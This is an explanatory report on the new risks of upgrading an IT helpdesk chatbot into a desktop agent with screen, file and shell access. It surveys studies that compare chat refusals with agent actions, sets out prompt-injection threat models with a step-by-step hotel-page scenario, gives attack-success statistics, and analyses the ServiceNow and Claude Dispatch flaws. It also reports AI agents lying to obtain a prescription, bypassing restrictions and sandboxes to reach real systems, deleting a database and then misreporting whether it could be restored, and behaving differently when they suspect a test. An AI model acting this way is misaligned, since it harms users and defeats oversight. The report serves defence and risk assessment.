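Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that developers train models to refuse mainly in text, and that a model chooses tool calls through processes partly separate from those that produce its text. If the processes were entirely separate, more training on written refusals would not change the model's tool calls.

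In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested that prediction on seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model had one tool, which fetched a web page, and received either a harmful request about the page or a request to summarise it. The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers, with no tool calls in any example.

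The training clearly carried over to tool calls in three models. The share of harmful requests on which the model called the tool fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of the benign requests. This is the best evidence that chat safety has some bearing on actions.

In the other four runs, two models stopped using the tool even for benign requests, one produced garbled tool calls, and the smallest became markedly less willing to help with harmless pages. Nawal and colleagues ran a single recipe once per model, so luck may explain some of the successes and failures. Their tool could only read, and fetching a page for a harmful purpose is very different from deleting a backup. They also found that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn, so the mismatch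 that *Mind the GAP* describes is not confined to large commercial models or to jailbreaks.

Not making the call wasn't always safe either. Mistral-7B rarely fetched the page, but in 64.5% of the cases where it didn't, it gave a harmful answer from its training data. It would have ranked as the safest of the seven models in an evaluation of actions alone, so the company needs to test the text as well as the actions.

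Measurements inside the models also suggest that whatever produces refusals in chat has some influence on actions but doesn't fully explain them. Gupta and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that is stronger for harmful chat requests than for benign ones. When the models had tools, the pattern was weaker in four of the five, and in all five a weak pattern predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the pattern to its chat strength prevented 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the others. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call at all.

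### Agents that operate a screen

The name of a tool like "retrieve patient record" describes what it does, but a desktop agent mostly clicks and types, and the same click can close a window or send a payment. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to operate a desktop from screenshots. They used 2,199 examples of ordinary tasks, 460 in which the agent avoids a hazard such as a fake website and then finishes the job, and only 81 refusals. To see what each kind of example contributed, they retrained the model on different mixtures for the same number of steps.

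| Training examples | Ordinary desktop tasks completed | Attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Tasks and hazards, no refusals | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Tasks and refusals, no hazards | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Removing the 81 refusals, 3% of the data, cut attack avoidance from 66.3% to 13.0%. Practice at operating a computer barely improved safety, so an upgrade that makes an agent better at repairing VPNs is no reason to expect better judgement from it.

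The score comes from OS-BLIND, a benchmark in which the instructions are harmless and the danger lies in the situation. An agent earns credit if harm doesn't occur, whether it refused, found a safe route or simply failed at the task. The score is unlikely to reflect general incompetence, since the agents completed similar shares of the ordinary tasks with and without refusal training. Excessive caution is harder to rule out. When Kang and colleagues replaced the hazard examples with more refusals, avoidance stayed at 66.7%, but the agents completed only 43.2% of ordinary tasks, a lower share than before.

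The experiment also doesn't compare chat with action directly. The refusals were part of the agent's training data, and nobody measured how often the starting model refuses in chat. The experiment does show that a few examples in the right setting can change an agent's behaviour drastically. Customers rarely know whether the vendor included such examples in the training data.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested what agents do when the user's goal itself is harmful. Their agents operated phones using the same cycle of screenshots and actions as a desktop agent. The researchers collected 144 cases of misuse, including fraud, harassment and fake reviews, and presented each to the model once as a question about whether the task was harmful and once as a task to carry out. They also ran 50 of the tasks on a real phone, where a person approved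 every step and blocked the final harmful tap.

| Model | Judged the task harmful | Refused to do it (same 144 tasks) | Refused on a real phone | Completed on a real phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 38.2% | 76% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 93.1% | 2.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 82.6% | 8.3% | 20% | 78% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68.8% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 60.4% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

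The models mostly recognized the harmful tasks as harmful and then did them anyway. They also judged between 85% and 100% of a set of benign tasks correctly, so they were not simply calling everything harmful. GPT-5.4 was the exception on the real phone, where it often started a task and refused partway through. A test that records only the first step would have missed many of those refusals, so short tests can make an agent seem less likely to refuse than it is.

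Two features of the study probably widen the gap. Asking about harm prompts the model to look for it in a way that an ordinary chat request doesn't, so the first column is not a chat refusal rate. Sun and colleagues also defined misuse by six laws and regulations, under which posts that flaunt wealth or argue against marriage can count. Many developers would not want their models to refuse such posts.

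When told to buy an ingredient for a highly toxic substance, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical diagnosis to get a prescription from an online doctor, then ordered and paid for the product. This was a single observed run, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

### The harness can change the answers too

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) found in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* that a model that refuses harmful requests in chat may answer them when it runs inside an agent harness. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first alone and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work. They measured harmful answers, not actions, and counted a request as a failure if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer.

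GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the plain requests both on its own and inside the STELLA harness, but on 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. GPT-6-Luna, the newest model, failed on 4% alone and no more than 4% in any harness. When an attacker rephrased each request in light of the model's earlier replies, GPT-6-Luna's failure rate rose from 2% alone to between 8% and 30% in a harness. Harnesses sometimes lowered the failure rate, as when CACTUS cut GPT-5.2's from 56% to 36% under the same attack.

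The tools do not seem to be the main cause. When the researchers switched off Biomni's tools, the adaptive attack still succeeded on 60% of requests with GPT-5.5, compared with 56% with the tools on and 2% for the model alone. Instructions, added context and repeated calls to the model may all contribute, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It also used only 50 requests from a single field and ran the adaptive attack once. Still, it suggests a company can't assume its chat evaluation holds, even for chat, once the model runs in a new harness. Lee and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the logic that connects them changes.

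GPT-6-Luna is the most recent model that any of the six studies measured systematically, and they measured only its answers, not its actions. None of them tests the flagship models of autumn 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The results for GPT-5.4 on phones and GPT-6-Luna on plain requests make it plausible that newer models do better, but the studies don't measure how well the refusals of today's flagship agents carry over from chat to actions.

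### What a chat evaluation is still good for

The company can keep the old evaluation as a baseline. If version 2 gives harmful answers that version 1 refused, the comparison shows that the upgrade, not the underlying model, is responsible. The company can also use the old requests to test actions by rewriting them as instructions ("open her mailbox" in place of "how do I open her mailbox?") and running them with the real tools and system prompt on a test laptop. The requests that the model failed in chat deserve particular attention, because all five models in Gupta and colleagues' study were more likely to make unsafe tool calls on requests they had failed in chat.

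A chat evaluation can also show how well a model would filter requests. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the text of each request, without the screenshot or the agent's instructions, it separated harmful from benign tasks with 92.6% accuracy. A helpdesk could screen requests this way before passing them to the agent. The filter would check only what the employee asks for, so it would miss a false diagnosis that the agent makes up halfway through a task, or an instruction hidden in a web page.

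If a vendor says its model refuses 95% of harmful requests in chat, buyers can't reliably use that figure to estimate how often the agent will refuse to act, or to choose between two agents. The figure is even less useful for predicting how often the agent will carry out harmless requests badly, which is probably the more common problem at a helpdesk.

Once the agent is running, a written refusal is also unreliable evidence that it didn't act. Suppose an employee asks the agent to switch off the security software and it answers that it can't. Her chat history will look reassuring, but only the harness's record of tool calls, or the laptop itself, can show whether the software is still on.

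## What new harms do screen, file and shell access make possible?

An agent that refused every harmful request from an employee could still damage her laptop. Harmful instructions can also come from a web page or a log file, and a mistake needs no harmful instruction at all. The threat model for version 1 of the helpdesk fitted into a few sentences. For version 2, each kind of device access needs its own row:

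| Access | What can be harmed | Where hostile instructions can enter | What the agent can do with them | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Anything visible, such as a payslip; any account the employee is signed in to | Web pages, emails, pop-up messages, images | Click, type, send messages, open other programs | Changed settings, usually; sent messages and disclosed data, no |
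| Files | Documents, stored passwords, the VPN's configuration | Logs, attachments, downloaded guides, even file names | Copy, overwrite or delete files; change how other programs behave | Deleted or altered files, if a backup exists; disclosed data, no |
| Shell | Everything the account can reach, including security settings and network drives | The output of any command, downloaded scripts, IT's own help articles | Almost anything the account allows, in one step | Sometimes, by reinstalling the laptop; effects elsewhere on the network, often not |

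Disclosure is permanent in every row. A backup can restore a deleted file, but nobody can retrieve a copy that has left the company.

### What each kind of access adds

Even an employee who closes her sensitive files first can't control what appears on the screen later. If a message from her doctor pops up during the repair, the next screenshot will include it, and the harness will send it to the model on the vendor's servers. Her private data leaves the laptop even though nobody attacked her and the agent made no mistake. Anthropic advises Cowork users to block healthcare portals, banking apps and dating apps for this reason.

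Control of the screen also gives the agent access to every account open on it. The employee is probably signed in to her mail and the company's HR system, so the agent can use both without a password. A form that grants access to "the laptop" may therefore grant access to her mailbox without mentioning it. Gariuolo and Vosseler warn that a breach of ChatGPT agent could expose sensitive data from connected accounts and logged-in websites. Anthropic runs Claude's code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, but Anthropic notes that there is no sandbox between Claude and the programs on the user's screen.

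A VPN log can contain text that a language model might follow as instructions, even though a technician would read the log as a record of events. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains why this is hard to fix. Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they can't reliably weigh those instructions by where they came from.

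An attacker can put instructions for an agent into a laptop's files without having access to the laptop. It may be enough to name a Wi-Fi network, send an attachment or publish a guide that the employee downloads. The instructions can go unnoticed for months until an agent opens the file. An agent that follows them and can also write files can damage documents or change the VPN's configuration so that the laptop tries to connect to the wrong server. Many VPN programs would reject a server without the right certificate, but the employee would still be offline.

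With a shell, the agent can delete a folder, upload its contents, or download and start a program with one line of text, without having to find a button for each action. If the agent had only a tool that restarts the VPN program, the worst result of a wrong call would be an unnecessary restart. With a general shell, only the account's permissions limit the damage. An ordinary account usually can't switch off the firewall on a company laptop, but it can copy every document the employee owns. A command can also schedule another command for next week, so the harm may continue after the employee closes the chat window.

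### The confused deputy

The operating system won't stop most of these harms, because the agent has permission to take the actions that cause them. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy explains the origin of the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

Norm Hardy had worked at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers also wanted the compiler to collect statistics, so they gave it permission to write to the system directory that held the statistics file. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user then named the billing file for the debugging output. The user wasn't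 allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy's diagnosis applies closely to the helpdesk upgrade. He argues that the code that wrote the debugging output had been correct and "became wrong when we added home files license", the permission for the directory, even though nobody had changed the code. Similarly, a model's tendency to follow instructions in whatever it reads does little harm while the model can only write answers, but becomes dangerous once the harness gives it a shell.

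Hardy thought the engineers could have found the problem in advance only by examining every case where the compiler wrote a file. Special rules didn't help much, because each new permission opened security holes in programs that had been safe and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. His last written version of the rule for opening a file needed 14 logical operators. He preferred a different way of granting access. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that sells security software, recommends the same approach for AI agents.

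An agent is harder to protect than Hardy's compiler was. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and its own licence, and it had no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's colleagues could add a command for switching between the two, but if a developer gave an agent such a switch, the model's output would control it, and a hostile web page might influence that output too. The compiler also behaved the same way every time, whereas an agent may ignore a hostile page's instructions one day and follow them the next.

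### An injection, step by step

Suppose the VPN fails in the hotel again, and version 2 has all three kinds of access. An indirect prompt injection could then proceed as follows:

1. The employee asks the agent to repair the connection, which she is entitled to do.
2. The agent opens the hotel's sign-in page, because the page is a likely cause of the fault.
3. Whoever controls the page has added a passage for support software, perhaps presented as a technical requirement of the network. The type can be so small or so pale that the employee never notices it.
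4. The harness adds the page to the model's input. The model may treat the passage as one more step in the repair.
5. The model returns a tool call that the repair doesn't need, for instance to change a security setting or open an unrelated document.
6. The harness carries out the call. The operating system checks only whether the agent's account has the necessary rights, and it does.
7. The agent finishes the real repair and reports that the VPN is working again.

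The login, the harness and the operating system all worked as designed. The employee got what she asked for, so she has no reason to complain. The harness recorded the extra call, but someone has to notice that it had nothing to do with the VPN.

### Why combinations matter more than single permissions

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can place text in front of it can make it collect the data and send it out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

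The VPN assistant can acquire all three permissions for good reasons. It reads logs and sign-in pages, which contain text from strangers. It opens configuration files, usually through an account that also covers the employee's documents. It also has to open network connections to test whether the VPN works. A reviewer who considered these permissions separately might reasonably approve each one.

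Of the three parts, a way to send stolen data out is the easiest to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can request a web page or load an image, and even a link that the user might click, because the address can contain stolen text. A chatbot that can print links in its answers may therefore have had this part since version 1. Read-only access to the employee's files could then supply the other two, even though it looks like the most harmless upgrade, because her files hold both her private data and text from other people.

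A form with ten permissions has ten lines to check, but those permissions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, too many to assess one by one. Reviewers can more practically mark whether each permission provides private data, outside text or a way to send something, then check whether any one agent has all three.

In June 2025 Willison listed 17 products and features in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and Anthropic's iPhone app. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He is more worried about users who combine tools from different suppliers, because no single vendor can then block that route for them. One connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, had all three parts by itself. It could read public comments that anyone could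 write, open private code and publish changes.

In 2025 Willison described a later case similar to the hotel page, in which the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page posing as a guide for developers contained the attackers' text in type one pixel high. Google's model Gemini collected passwords and code from the user's workspace and sent them out through a browser that it controlled. The demonstration doesn't show how often criminals do the same.

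The trifecta describes data theft, so a company that guards only against that will miss sabotage. An agent can follow a stranger's instructions to switch off a firewall or delete a folder without having private data or a way to send it. Anthropic's two conditions, reading outside content and being able to take harmful actions, also cover sabotage. Almost any useful repair agent meets both.

### How often attacks succeed

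Model developers measure how well their models resist injection and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Many of the figures below come from benchmarks by the security firm Gray Swan. An attempt is one try by an attacker, and the later columns give the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

| Model | Test | 1 attempt | 10 or 15 attempts | 100 or 200 attempts |
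|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% (10) | 63% (100) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, no added safeguards | 17.8% | | 78.6% (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, safeguards on | | | 57.1% (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | | | 0% (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) | |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) | |
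| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan | | 16.5% (15) | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan | | 20.0% (15) | |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gray Swan | | 20.8% (15) | |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's account of that model's February 2026 system card. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the remaining figures from the Opus 5 system card in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5 may not be comparable with the later ones because the attacks and the number of attempts differ.

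Opus 4.6's vulnerability to attack depended heavily on the kind of access it had. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, the first attempt succeeded more than one time in six. Over 200 attempts, safeguards only reduced the attacker's chance of success from 78.6% to 57.1%. A vendor's coding result is therefore of little use to a company that wants an agent to click through a VPN's settings.

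Newer Claude models do much better. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, a July 2026 article in The Decoder, bases its headline on a test of browser agents in Anthropic's own software, in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That is impressive, but it doesn't establish a success rate of zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. Real attackers will also look for methods that the test left out.

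Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but that it is in some respects more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which followed in October, roughly matched Anthropic's larger models against attackers who adapted their methods, but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness there was in graphical computer use, which was also the weak point for Opus 4.6. Most of the Haiku tests left out the extra protections that Anthropic applies in its products, so the products may be safer than these results suggest.

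The comparison with OpenAI's models deserves some caution because Anthropic published it in a card for its own product, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain by the choice of benchmark alone. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal for this threat. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Buyers also need to know what a reported attack success rate measures. For its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and reported the share of all attempts that succeeded. If the attacker succeeded once in each of ten environments, the rate would be 10 in 1,000, or 1%, even though the attacker had succeeded in every environment.

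### What a 1% success rate adds up to

If each hostile exposure succeeds with probability p, and exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The agent resists one exposure with probability 1 − p and resists all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 1% and 200 exposures, this gives

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 1 − 0.134 ≈ 87%.

If each attack's success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is still about 18%. Keeping that chance under 5% would require a success rate below roughly one in 3,900. This is why Willison dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If the other 5% all succeed, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries.

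The number n includes only exposures to hostile content, and most hotel pages are harmless. If the helpdesk agent makes 10,000 repairs a year and meets a hostile instruction in one out of 1,000, there are ten exposures and the chance of at least one success is about 10%. At one hostile instruction in every 50 repairs, there would be 200 exposures. Nobody knows the rate for a particular company, and it will probably rise as desktop agents become more common and therefore more worthwhile to attack.

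The results for Opus 4.5 contradict the assumption that attack attempts are independent. If they were, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give an attacker a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one.

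Suppose, as an extreme example, that attacks on the agent succeed half the time in 2% of situations and never succeed in the rest. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one situation at random and tries 200 times has only about a 2% chance of ever succeeding. But if 200 employees each meet a different hostile page in a different situation, the exposures are independent, and the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 87%. A benchmark in which the success rate levels off after many attempts is therefore little reassurance for a company whose employees use the agent in many different situations.

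Dependence between attempts can also make things worse. If an attacker learns from each failure, the success rate rises from one attempt to the next and the formula gives too low a figure. And when every laptop runs the same model with the same instructions, a page that works on one may work on all of them. In the most extreme case, 200 laptops open the same page and either all resist the attack or, with a probability of 1%, all are compromised. The chance of at least one success is then 1% instead of 87%. The expected number of compromised laptops is two in both cases, but here there is a 1% chance of losing all 200 on one day. An IT department can probably cope with two compromised laptops, but 200 could bring the company to a halt.

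### Harm without an attacker

Accidents accumulate in the same way, except that every repair counts as an exposure. At the invented rate of one damaging step per 2,000 repairs, a helpdesk that makes 10,000 repairs a year should expect about five damaged laptops, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. With ten hostile exposures and a 1% success rate, the expected number of compromised laptops is 0.1. Under these assumptions, accidents are 50 times as common as successful attacks, though attackers will usually aim to do more harm than breaking a VPN.

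Agents that operate desktop programs still fail often. Microsoft says the computer use tool in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, succeeds on about 80% of web tasks and about 35% of tasks in desktop applications. The same task can produce different results on different runs, and the agent sometimes gets stuck in a loop. Many failures do no harm because the agent never finds the right menu, but others leave a task half done. Microsoft warns that ambiguous instructions or unexpected content on the screen can lead to unintended actions that affect the device, its data or connected accounts.

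The feature's human supervision wouldn't catch all of these harms. It pauses the agent when a check detects a possible malicious instruction or an action that may be irreversible or unpermitted, but it doesn't support general requests for confirmation. Microsoft says the check can also miss things. For example, it may not flag an agent that misunderstands "reset my connection" and deletes a profile the employee needs.

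Gariuolo and Vosseler identify unintended file deletion as an irreversible consequence that earlier versions of ChatGPT did not risk. Other agents have deleted data by mistake. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The agent also wrongly stated that it couldn't restore the data. An agent's account of the damage after an accident is therefore no more reliable than its written refusals.

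Anthropic says Cowork always asks before it permanently deletes a file. But it also says Claude's clicks and typing on the screen bypass the permission checks that apply to other Cowork tools. A company should test whether Cowork still asks when Claude empties the recycle bin with the mouse.

Agents can also exceed their authorised scope while completing a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of this behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these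 cases much less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September.

The workarounds are the most relevant to the VPN. Suppose the company has locked the configuration file because a faulty edit once cut off a whole department. An agent told to restore the connection may treat the lock as another fault to fix, copy the file elsewhere and start the VPN program from there. The employee would probably be pleased, and nobody in IT would know that the agent had bypassed a safeguard. A technician might do the same under time pressure, but would be more likely to know why the file was locked.

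The more serious incidents occurred during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, dated July 30, 2026, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during these evaluations and then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Because the models were doing security exercises, these incidents are weak evidence of how often a helpdesk agent would attack anyone. But they show that a task description and a test environment may fail to confine a capable model.

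Anthropic has also measured how readily its models leave a test environment. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without leaving it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in these shares of the scenarios:

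| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The scenarios deliberately tempted the models, so a helpdesk agent doing an ordinary repair should cross its limits much less often. The decline from 39% to 3.1% within a few months also suggests that developers can train much of this behaviour away. But Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1% figure would understate how often it crosses its limits in real use.

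The VPN assistant cannot fix some faults within its permissions, for instance when the repair needs an administrator's password and the agent has only the employee's account. If a colleague once saved that password in a text file on the laptop, the agent could find it through file access and use it through the shell to gain administrator rights that the company never granted.

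## What goes wrong when the agent inherits the chatbot's login and channels?

An attacker who gets into an employee's chat can give the agent instructions directly, without hiding them in a web page. When the company upgrades its helpdesk, employees keep the same chat window and the login that the harness uses to identify them. The company chose that login for version 1, when an intruder could read an employee's tickets and get advice about her VPN. In version 2, the intruder could use the agent to run commands on her laptop, and the harness would treat every request as hers.

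The agent inherits the chatbot's login and the channel it uses to ask for confirmation. The company may never have decided that a chat login should be enough for device access. Security researchers have disclosed two cases, one at ServiceNow and one at Anthropic, in which similar arrangements let someone else direct an agent in a user's name.

### ServiceNow: an email address as proof of identity

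ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run their IT helpdesks and other internal services. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can do only what developers have scripted, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Employees can reach it through Slack or Teams without logging in to ServiceNow, so it needs another way to identify them.

According to Chen's article for ServiceNow's user community, ServiceNow authenticates the program that passes on the message, then links the message to a user's account by the email address that the program supplies. In the ready-made connections to messaging apps, the linking happens automatically if an employee uses the same address for both accounts, according to ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations*. This is a reasonable convenience for a chatbot, because the employee has normally signed in to the messaging app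 already and the fixed scripts limit what a wrong match could do.

ServiceNow later extended the chatbot's interface so that outside AI agents could communicate with ServiceNow's own agents. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for cloud software, found two flaws in the new connections. They used the same secret for every customer, so anyone who obtained it could contact any customer's system where the connections were active. ServiceNow then accepted whatever email address the caller supplied as proof of identity, without asking for a password or a second factor such as a code from an app.

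AppOmni judged the risk from these two flaws alone to be "relatively minimal". An attacker could phish the support staff with a message that seemed to come from a colleague, but would never see the answer, because ServiceNow sent replies to a preset address.

With AI agents behind the interface, the same flaws let an outsider take over the platform. Costello found that a hidden part of the chatbot could start any active agent that the supposed user was allowed to run, even if the customer had never offered that agent in a chat. One example agent that ServiceNow shipped with the application could create records in any database table. In his demonstration, an outsider posing as an administrator had this agent create an account with full administrator rights, then logged in to it.

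Four acts of trust made this possible:

1. The interface trusted any caller who had the shared secret.
2. The account-linking system trusted the caller's claim about who the user was.
3. The agent trusted the linked account, and so worked with an administrator's rights.
4. The agent trusted the next message in the conversation to be the administrator's confirmation.

The fourth is easy to miss because the agent did ask for confirmation, once before creating the account and again before giving it administrator rights. The attacker couldn't see either question but could write in the conversation, and the agent accepted answers from there.

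AppOmni reported the problem on October 23, 2025, and by October 30 ServiceNow had replaced the secret and removed the example agent. ServiceNow published the flaw on January 12, 2026 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, and classifies the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". The flaw let strangers impersonate users, and the classification system has separate categories for faulty authentication. The label used here suggests a second remedy, which is to limit what the agent can do. If the agent had been able to create only support tickets, an impostor could have done much less with it.

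AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, so readers can discount the superlative. ServiceNow itself confirms the central finding in the CVE entry, which says that someone without a login could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported no evidence of real attacks, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on January 14.

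The case is only partly an example of inheritance, because the shared secret arrived with the agents. The interface and the practice of linking accounts by email address were older, and had been tolerable while they gave access only to a chatbot.

### Claude Dispatch: from a website to a computer

Dispatch is a feature of Claude that lets a user send a task from her phone and have Claude carry it out on her computer. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* explains that Claude uses the file access and connected services she has already set up, with no separate configuration for the phone. Tasks sent from the phone therefore run with all her existing permissions. Anthropic warns about this chain of devices and advises connecting them only if you are "comfortable with what they could do, not just what you intend them to do".

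Dispatch accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, Claude's website, as well as from the phone, Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape*, published on November 4, 2026 by the security company Forever Security. The site showed no link to Dispatch, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), so users had little reason to suspect this.

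A browser session keeps a user logged in from page to page, and it also covers whatever browser extensions do on those pages. An extension is a small program that adds a function to the browser, such as blocking advertisements, and many extensions have permission to read and change the sites a user visits. An extension with that permission for claude.ai can type into the page and press its buttons, and the site may treat this as the user's own activity. This can happen even if the extension wasn't malicious when the user installed it, because an attacker could take over its updates or exploit a flaw in it.

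Here the user trusted the extension to change a website, the website accepted everything sent through her session, and Claude Desktop followed instructions from her account. The extension could therefore run code on her computer, although she had given it access only to a web page.

In Weizman's test, a script on claude.ai directed Claude Desktop to install a software package that opened the Calculator, a harmless program that researchers often use to prove they can run code. Claude hesitated over the unfamiliar package until it received a reassuring message in the user's name. Claude's approval prompts appeared on the web page that the script controlled, so the script approved them. The attack worked only if the user was signed in to both the website and the desktop app, Dispatch was turned on, the computer was awake and the app was open.

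The browser and Claude Desktop were on the same computer in that test. Weizman also describes an extension on a home computer that reaches a work laptop because its owner uses one personal Claude account on both. The researchers did not demonstrate this version of the attack, but it is plausible because Dispatch exists to connect devices, and they say they have seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch turned on at their customers. Weizman also claims that two related features, Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but The Hacker News notes that the write-up includes no test of either.

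Anthropic's response is known mainly from the researchers. They say they reported the flaw on May 14, and that five days later Anthropic confirmed it but treated the report as a duplicate because its own staff had already found the problem. On October 13, Anthropic reportedly told them it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. But in early November, after that date had passed, Dispatch was still available to existing users, though not to new ones, according to Anthropic's help page, and the researchers said the flaw could still be exploited.

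*Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Anthropic emailed users on November 30 to say it would shut Dispatch down in stages from December 7, after about nine months of service. Each user gets seven days' notice before losing access, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic dice addio a Dispatch* (2026), so Dispatch is still running for existing users as of December 2. Anthropic directs most of them to Projects, which can also carry out tasks on a user's computer, so the shutdown doesn't settle whether a web session should be able to direct a desktop agent.

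ServiceNow fixed its flaw seven days after the report, while at Anthropic almost seven months will have passed between the report and the start of the shutdown. This is probably partly because ServiceNow could replace a secret and remove one agent, whereas remote instructions are the whole purpose of Dispatch. A company that finds such a problem in its own helpdesk may also have to choose between leaving it unfixed and removing a feature its employees rely on.

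### A login for conversation becomes authority to act

| | ServiceNow | Claude Dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| What identified the user | A secret shared by all customers, plus an email address | A signed-in session on claude.ai |
| What an impostor could do without the agent | Send messages to support staff in a colleague's name | Read and write in the user's Claude chats |
| What the agent added | Control of the whole platform | Code running on the user's computer |
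| Who could see the request for confirmation | Not the attacker | The attacker |
| Who could answer it | The attacker | The attacker |
| What researchers demonstrated | Creation of an administrator's account by an outsider | A harmless program, started on the same computer |
| What they only described | Other misuse, such as opening a lasting route into the data | The same attack on a second computer |

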